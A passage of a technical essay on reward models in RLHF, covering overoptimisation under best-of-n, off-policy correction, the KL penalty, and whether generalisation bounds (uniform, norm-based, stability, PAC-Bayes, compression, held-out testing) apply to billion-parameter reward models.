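A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to as many as 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The researchers measured the peak gold reward on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best-of-n peak, compared with 99.0% for a + b log M and 80.3% for a + b√M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, while √(log M) fitted the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy better. The researchers tested the largest proxy only with noiseless labels, and √(log M) fitted it best.

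The evidence supports slow growth better than it supports the exact formula. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of only 8.0, so with p = 1 the formula predicts that the gain stops growing after about 1,500 comparisons. The measured gain kept growing, which would require p to be well below 1, but the experiment doesn't estimate p.

The theory also does not account for the fall in true reward. Its proxy is the average true reward given the comparisons, which can't overrate the chosen response on average, so the gain levels off instead of reversing. A proxy fitted by maximum likelihood can overrate the chosen response on average, as the four-response example shows.

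### Reweighting the old comparisons

When the policy's responses differ from those in the data, one remedy is to give more weight to the comparisons that resemble what the policy now writes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* multiplies the loss on each comparison by an *importance weight*. Each response's probability under the current policy is divided by its probability under the original model, and the weight is the product of the two responses' ratios. The weighted average loss then has the same expected value as the loss on fresh comparisons from the current policy.

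This matters most when no reward model in the class is exactly right. The model that fits best on the original responses may then differ from the one that fits best on the new ones, even with unlimited data.

The paper's error bound is proportional to W, the largest possible weight. For the linear reward model with 100,000 comparisons, the bound on the excess loss is 0.044W. It becomes useless at W = 13, where it exceeds the 0.566 we can guarantee without data. A policy reaches that point by making both responses in a comparison 3.6 times as likely. Response probabilities are products over many tokens, so real weights can be much larger.

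The experiments used a gold model with 8 billion parameters and retrained the reward model once or twice during reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response:

| Task and policy | Standard method | With two corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
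| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the Pythia 1B summaries had repeated runs, with three random seeds.

Importance weighting probably didn't produce most of this improvement. To limit variance, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They also changed the penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model, so that it measures distance from the most recent policy instead. In a single-seed test, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, and changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one correction and 71.7% with two, so retraining may still help. Simply weakening the standard penalty didn't match the full method.

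### Staying close to the original model

Most RLHF training maximises the average score minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the original model. Zhu and colleagues regard this penalty as a practical form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. It is cruder than their estimator, since it penalises a move towards a well-tested response as much as a move towards an untested one that the original model writes equally often.

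In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold reward at a given distance from the original model, but they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The penalised objective has a simple solution, in which the policy gives each response its original probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the bad response at the start of this section, which has a score of 1 while all others have 0, this gives:

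| β | Probability of the bad response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% |
| 0.2 | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% |

A strong penalty makes the mistake almost harmless, but a weak one gives hardly any protection. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* used β = 0.05 by default.

Wu and colleagues prove that pessimism isn't needed with this penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the solution can't change any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β). Data that cover the original model therefore also cover every policy that training could choose. The theorem doesn't contradict the four-response example, where a₄ never appears in the data, because a reference policy that sometimes chose a₄ would have an infinite coverage coefficient.

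The penalty also makes the regret fall faster, as 1/n instead of 1/√n. The penalised objective is flat at its maximum, so a reward error of size e adds only about e²/β to the regret, and the mean squared error falls as 1/n. This regret is measured on the penalised objective, so a policy with low regret can still be far from the best true reward.

Theorem 4 of Wu and colleagues guarantees a regret of at most ε when the number of comparisons is at least

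(6/β) exp(2/β + 1) C₀ log(N/η) / ε,

where N is the number of candidate reward models and C₀ measures how well the data cover the original model. With C₀ = 1, N = 1,000, η = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this is about 12,000 comparisons for β = 1, but 8 trillion for β = 0.1. The simulations, which had six responses and five features, used β = 1. At that setting no response can become more than 2.7 times as likely, so they tested greedy training only where it is safest.

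### Collecting fresh comparisons

Collecting new comparisons of the policy's own responses helps correct the mistake, because people see the overrated response once the policy starts giving it. It would win about 27 of 100 comparisons with ordinary responses, and refitting the reward model on these results would almost certainly lower its score.

Wu and colleagues analyse a method of this kind. Each round compares a response from the current policy with one from the original model, refits the reward by maximum likelihood and uses the refitted reward with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. The total regret over T rounds grows only as log T, multiplied by exp(1/β) and by a measure of how often new comparisons can still reveal something that earlier ones didn't. In the simulations, the method's regret was slightly higher than that of methods that deliberately explore, but it grew at a similar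 rate.

New comparisons correct overrated responses faster than underrated ones, because the policy produces the overrated ones more often. The penalty keeps every response possible, but with β = 0.1 an underrated response can become 22,000 times rarer than in the original model. The original model still supplies one response in each comparison, but a good response that it rarely writes may not be compared for a long time.

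## Does the bound say anything about reward models with billions of parameters?

The linear reward model has only 4,096 trainable parameters because the language model beneath it stays frozen. Engineers often train that language model too, which raises the number to billions.

### Seven billion parameters in the net bound

In the linear example, a uniform deviation of 0.1 required about 1,600 comparisons per parameter. With the same constants, a model with 7 billion parameters would require about 11 trillion comparisons.

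The UltraFeedback dataset has about 64,000 annotations (Liu, Xu and colleagues, *VRM*, 2026), which came from GPT-4 rather than people. The bound requires about 180 million times as many, or roughly 1,400 from every person alive. With 64,000 comparisons, the bound reaches 0.1 only if the reward model has at most 38 trainable parameters.

These figures keep the Lipschitz constant at 2, which is far too low for a deep network. When an early weight changes, each later layer can magnify the effect by up to the *spectral norm* of that layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. With 30 later layers of spectral norm 10, the effect can grow by a factor of 10^30. Attention layers also multiply their inputs together, so their Lipschitz constant is finite only if something, such as normalisation, bounds those inputs.

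Even a Lipschitz constant of 10^30 has a limited effect, because it enters the bound only through a logarithm. The net has to be about 10^30 times finer, which adds 69 per parameter to the logarithm of the covering number, previously about 7 per parameter. The number of comparisons required rises about tenfold, to 110 trillion. Applying the union bound directly to 16-bit parameters, without a net, requires about 16 trillion comparisons whatever the Lipschitz constant is, so the main obstacle is the number of parameters, not the depth.

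### A case where every uniform bound fails

For the linear reward model, a better proof greatly reduced the requirement. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that sometimes no such proof exists. They construct a model that predicts new data almost perfectly, even though its uniform deviation is close to 1, the largest possible value for an error rate.

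Their example is a linear classifier with two classes. If the inputs are feature differences and the class is the response that won, it is also a linear reward model. Each feature difference has two parts:

- The signal is a short vector, of length 2/√n, that always points towards the preferred response.
- The noise is a random Gaussian vector of length about 5.7. It has nothing to do with the preference, and it has far more coordinates than there are comparisons.

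Training takes one gradient step from zero. The resulting weights are the sum, over all comparisons, of the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's features.

Suppose there are 1,000 training comparisons and a million noise coordinates. On a new comparison, the signal adds 4 to the margin in favour of the preferred response, and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation about 1, so the model picks the wrong response about 4 times in 100,000. On a training comparison, the noise adds about 32 because the weights contain that comparison's own noise vector, so the margin is about 36.

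If we reverse the noise in every training comparison but keep the signal and the winner, the margins fall from about 36 to about −28, so the model gets every comparison in this mirror dataset wrong. Yet the mirror dataset was exactly as likely to be collected as the original, because the noise was equally likely to point either way.

A uniform bound can exclude a set of datasets with total probability η, but it must hold for every model at once on the rest. A random dataset and its mirror both remain with probability at least 1 − 2η, which is at least 1/2 if η is at most 1/4. So at least one remaining dataset has a mirror that also remains. The model trained on that dataset has a population error near 0 but an error of 1 on the mirror, so the uniform deviation is nearly 1.

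Choosing a smaller class of models doesn't help, because Nagarajan and Kolter already restrict the class to models that training produces from the remaining datasets. Their result holds even if all of these models predict new data almost perfectly.

This doesn't contradict the bounds for the running example, which limit the weights and features to length 1. Here the weights have length about 190. Scaling the weights and features down to length 1 would shrink the margin on new comparisons from 4 to about 0.004, and a model with margins that small has a log loss close to 0.693 on any dataset.

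Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained network. The network had 100,000 hidden units and classified points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the number of training points rose from about 4,000 to 65,000. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every point.

### What the replies recover

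The result doesn't rule out uniform convergence for training with explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. It also concerns only two-sided bounds, which limit the gap between empirical and population loss in both directions. A bound on excess loss only requires that the population loss at the fitted parameter isn't much higher than the empirical loss. In the construction, the large gap arises because the empirical loss is higher than the population loss, which doesn't violate this requirement. However, Nagarajan and Kolter point out that existing techniques bound both directions and that making them one-sided is difficult.

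Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a substitute for the trained model. If ĥ is the trained model and Q the substitute, then

L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ) = [L(ĥ) − L(Q)] + [L(Q) − L̂(Q)] + [L̂(Q) − L̂(ĥ)].

The middle bracket needs a uniform bound only over the possible substitutes, which can form a much smaller class. In the example above, a natural substitute is the same model with its noise weights set to zero. The other brackets need a separate calculation, which here would show that the noise rarely changes the winner of a new comparison. Negrea and colleagues compare the method to a covering argument in which the substitutes form the net, except that some models may be far from their substitutes.

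They do this for a similar example and for linear regression with more features than observations, where the substitute is the model that the same procedure would fit to noiseless labels. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) studies the two-sphere example with an exact formula for a network trained by gradient descent. These calculations depend on simple data distributions, and none covers a language model fitted to human preferences.

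Researchers still disagree about whether capacity bounds explain generalization in large networks. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) calls covering-number, Rademacher and weight-norm bounds vacuous at practical scale. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, cite evidence on both sides and conclude that it is unclear whether such explanations apply to practical networks.

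### Training fewer parameters

The simplest way to get a useful bound is to train fewer parameters. If the language model is frozen and only the last layer is trained, the bounds for the linear reward model apply unchanged, including the Rademacher bound of 0.021 for 100,000 comparisons. The bounds require features that don't depend on the comparisons, so the language model can't have been trained on those comparisons.

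Low-rank adapters reduce the number of parameters less. The adapters that Wang and colleagues used for an 8-billion-parameter model have 6.8 million parameters, so they would need about 11 billion comparisons at the same rate.

The best model in a small class may still be poor. Ebtekar and colleagues note that uniform convergence limits overfitting but can't guarantee a low training loss.

### Measuring the weights instead of counting them

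Norm-based bounds for deep networks depend on the size of the weights instead of the number of parameters, as the Rademacher bound did for the linear model. But the product of the layers' spectral norms multiplies the bound, whereas the Lipschitz constant appeared only inside a logarithm in the parameter-counting bound. Norm-based covers of transformers add the attention matrices to this product.

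We can roughly estimate the effect on preference data by multiplying the main term of the linear Rademacher bound, 4/√n, by the product of 32 spectral norms and ignoring all other factors. If each norm is 1.1, getting this term down to 0.1 takes about 700,000 comparisons. If each is 1.5, it takes about 300 trillion, far more than a parameter-counting bound would require for a 7-billion-parameter model.

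The norms also change with the amount of data. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits, stopping when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As the number of examples n grew, the test error fell as n^(−0.43). But the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and two leading norm-based bounds increased at least as fast as n^0.68. This problem was less severe with larger training batches.

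### Bounding the parameter error directly

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove the floor in Zhu and colleagues' error bound for nonlinear rewards. The floor came from the score's second derivatives, which the loss multiplies, for each comparison, by the difference between the person's choice and its true probability. Zhu and colleagues bounded this term by a constant, but the differences have mean zero, so the term's average at the true parameters shrinks like 1/√n. Chen and colleagues then limit how much the second derivatives can change between the true and fitted parameters. Under their conditions, the error tends to zero as the data accumulate.

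The paper presents its result as placing no restriction on the complexity of the reward class, but the bound's main term is of order √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of comparisons. This term also depends on α, which measures how well the comparisons test the parameter direction they test least. α is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix obtained by taking each margin's gradient with respect to the parameters and averaging the outer products of these gradients with themselves. The paper acknowledges that the bound is vacuous when α is zero. This is always the case when there are more parameters than comparisons, because the n gradients can't span more than n directions.

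The number of comparisons n must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of parameters d, because the proof contains a correction of order d/√n that must stay small. For 7 billion parameters, that means about 2 × 10^22 comparisons, even if all the other constants equal 1. The theorem also requires the parameters to lie in a ball whose radius shrinks roughly like 1/d.

For small models, α can still help engineers choose which comparisons to collect. Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot, using a reward model with 84 parameters. After training on 100 comparisons, the model predicted 73.4% of preferences correctly. Adding 50 random samples raised this to 77.4%, while adding 50 chosen to increase α instead raised it to 96.4%.

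### Stability of the training procedure

*Algorithmic stability* measures how much the trained model changes if we replace one training example. If replacing one example never changes the loss on any comparison by more than s, the population loss exceeds the empirical loss by at most s on average. The argument involves only models that training can produce, so it needs no covering number.

This works well for a linear reward fitted with a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖². The penalty makes the training objective curve upwards at a rate of at least λ in every direction. Replacing one of n comparisons changes the slope of the objective by at most 2Λ/n, where Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, so the minimiser moves by at most 2Λ/(λn). The loss on any comparison then changes by at most 2Λ²/(λn).

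With Λ = 2, λ = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, this bound is 0.008, regardless of the number of features. If the best parameter has length at most 1, the penalty adds at most 0.005, so the excess loss is at most 0.013 on average. The Rademacher argument gave a limit of 0.030, but that limit holds with 95% probability and not just on average.

A deep network's loss isn't convex, so the penalty no longer guarantees that the minimiser moves only slightly. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) notes that stability bounds can be vacuous for high-capacity models that fit their training data exactly. It adds that theorists lack a sharp result showing when stability explains generalization and when it can't.

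Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, apply stability to the policy instead of the reward model. They prove that a policy trained on n prompts comes within order 1/√n of the best achievable objective, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the rate does not depend explicitly on dimension. But they assume the true rewards are available during training, so the theorem does not cover fitting a reward to preferences.

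The bound can also depend on the dimension d through its assumptions. The features of any new response must lie within order 1/n of the directions explored in training, with a constant that depends on how unevenly they were explored. The features of all possible responses to a prompt must be linearly independent, which allows at most d responses per prompt, and a language model can write far more. Stochastic gradient ascent needs n⁴ steps to reach the 1/√n rate, or about 10^19 for 64,000 prompts. The simulations supporting the rate used 24 and 32 dimensions.

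### PAC-Bayes and compression

A *PAC-Bayes* bound applies to a probability distribution over models instead of a single model. Its penalty is the KL divergence between that distribution and a *prior* chosen before seeing the data. A large network can therefore have a good bound if training doesn't move the distribution far from the prior.

Liu, Xu and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for their reward model, which draws random features for each response before scoring it. The share of new pairs that the model misranks is at most its training error plus

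√( (D + log(1/η) + 2.5 log n + 8) / (2n − 1) ).

D measures how far the distributions of the random features are from the prior, summed over all n training comparisons, so the penalty doesn't necessarily shrink as n grows.

This bound can never fall below 50%, the error rate of random guessing. If the features followed the prior, the two responses in a pair would have identically distributed features, so the model would misrank at least half the pairs. By Pinsker's inequality, moving the distributions away from the prior can reduce the training error by at most √(D/(2n)), and the penalty is larger than that reduction. The theorem therefore can't support the paper's claim that this model generalises better than an ordinary reward model.

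Compression bounds use a prior that favours models with short descriptions. They are a form of the union bound in which each model gets its own share of the failure probability. A model that takes C bits to describe gets a share of roughly 2^(−C). Hoeffding's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − η, the accuracy of every model on new data is at least its training accuracy minus

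√( (C log 2 + 2 log C + log(1/η)) / (2n) ).

A bound based on description length needs no covering net or Lipschitz constant, and its complexity penalty depends on the length of the model's description instead of its number of parameters. The description only has to specify how training changed the original language model, provided that the original model didn't depend on the data used to train the reward model.

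In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used this method for Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on tasks where a program checks the answer, so the result concerns a policy's accuracy, not a reward model.

They first trained a *teacher* with ordinary adapters, then trained a *student* with only 3,984 trainable numbers to imitate it. They shortened the student's description further by rounding each number to one of five values. The penalty in the bound depends only on the length of this final description, so the teacher's size doesn't matter. The table gives the gap between the student's measured accuracy and the accuracy guaranteed at 95% confidence, calculated from the paper's formula. The gap includes small allowances for random answers and for measuring accuracy on a sample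 of 4,096 prompts.

| Task | Training prompts | Description length | Guarantee below measured accuracy by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

The guarantees were 9 to 51 points above the original language model's accuracy, which shows that training produced a real improvement. However, they apply only to the student, which kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance. Ordinary adapters were too large even at their smallest setting. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a summary of the work, states that such an adapter is more than 500 times too big for 500,000 prompts and a penalty of about 0.1.

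The same formula would apply to a compressed reward model. With 64,000 comparisons, the penalty would be 14 points for a description of 3,426 bits and 21 points for one of 7,726 bits. A reward model that ranked 80% of its training pairs correctly would have a guaranteed accuracy of 66% or 59%, which is better than guessing. Experiments would be needed to determine whether a reward model compressed this much can still rank 80% of pairs correctly.

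### Testing on fresh comparisons

The compression penalty disappears if the evaluation data played no part in choosing the model, as Zhu, Alur and Kang also show. With 3,000 fresh, independent comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured accuracy of one finished reward model within

√( log(40) / 6,000 ) = 0.025

of its true accuracy with 95% probability, or 2.5 percentage points. This holds for 4,096 parameters, 7 billion or any other number.

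Engineers often save many checkpoints during training and keep the one that tests best. For 100 checkpoints, a union bound replaces log(40) with log(4,000), which raises the limit to 3.7 points. This limit holds for all 100 checkpoints at once, so it also holds for the one they keep. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a validation set can make any class of models effectively small in this way.

The log loss is harder to test because its range is larger. If margins can reach 10, the same 3,000 comparisons determine one model's loss only to within 0.25.

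Unlike a uniform bound, the test covers only models chosen without looking at its results. If engineers use the scores to make 20 yes-or-no decisions about what to train next, they could end up with any of about a million final models, and covering all of them raises the limit to 5.4 points. That is still modest, but after hundreds of such decisions the test guarantees little.

A held-out test doesn't show how much better the model could have been. If a reward model predicts 70% of choices correctly, the other 30% could reflect disagreement between people, a poor model class or too little data. With a uniform bound, we can compare the fitted model with the best one in its class, even if nobody trained that one. The bound also gives a sufficient sample size in advance, which a test can't do.

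Some algorithms need guarantees for many models at once. For example, the guarantee for Zhan and colleagues' pessimistic method depends on the accuracy of every reward model the method keeps. Nobody can test them all individually, because there are usually infinitely many.
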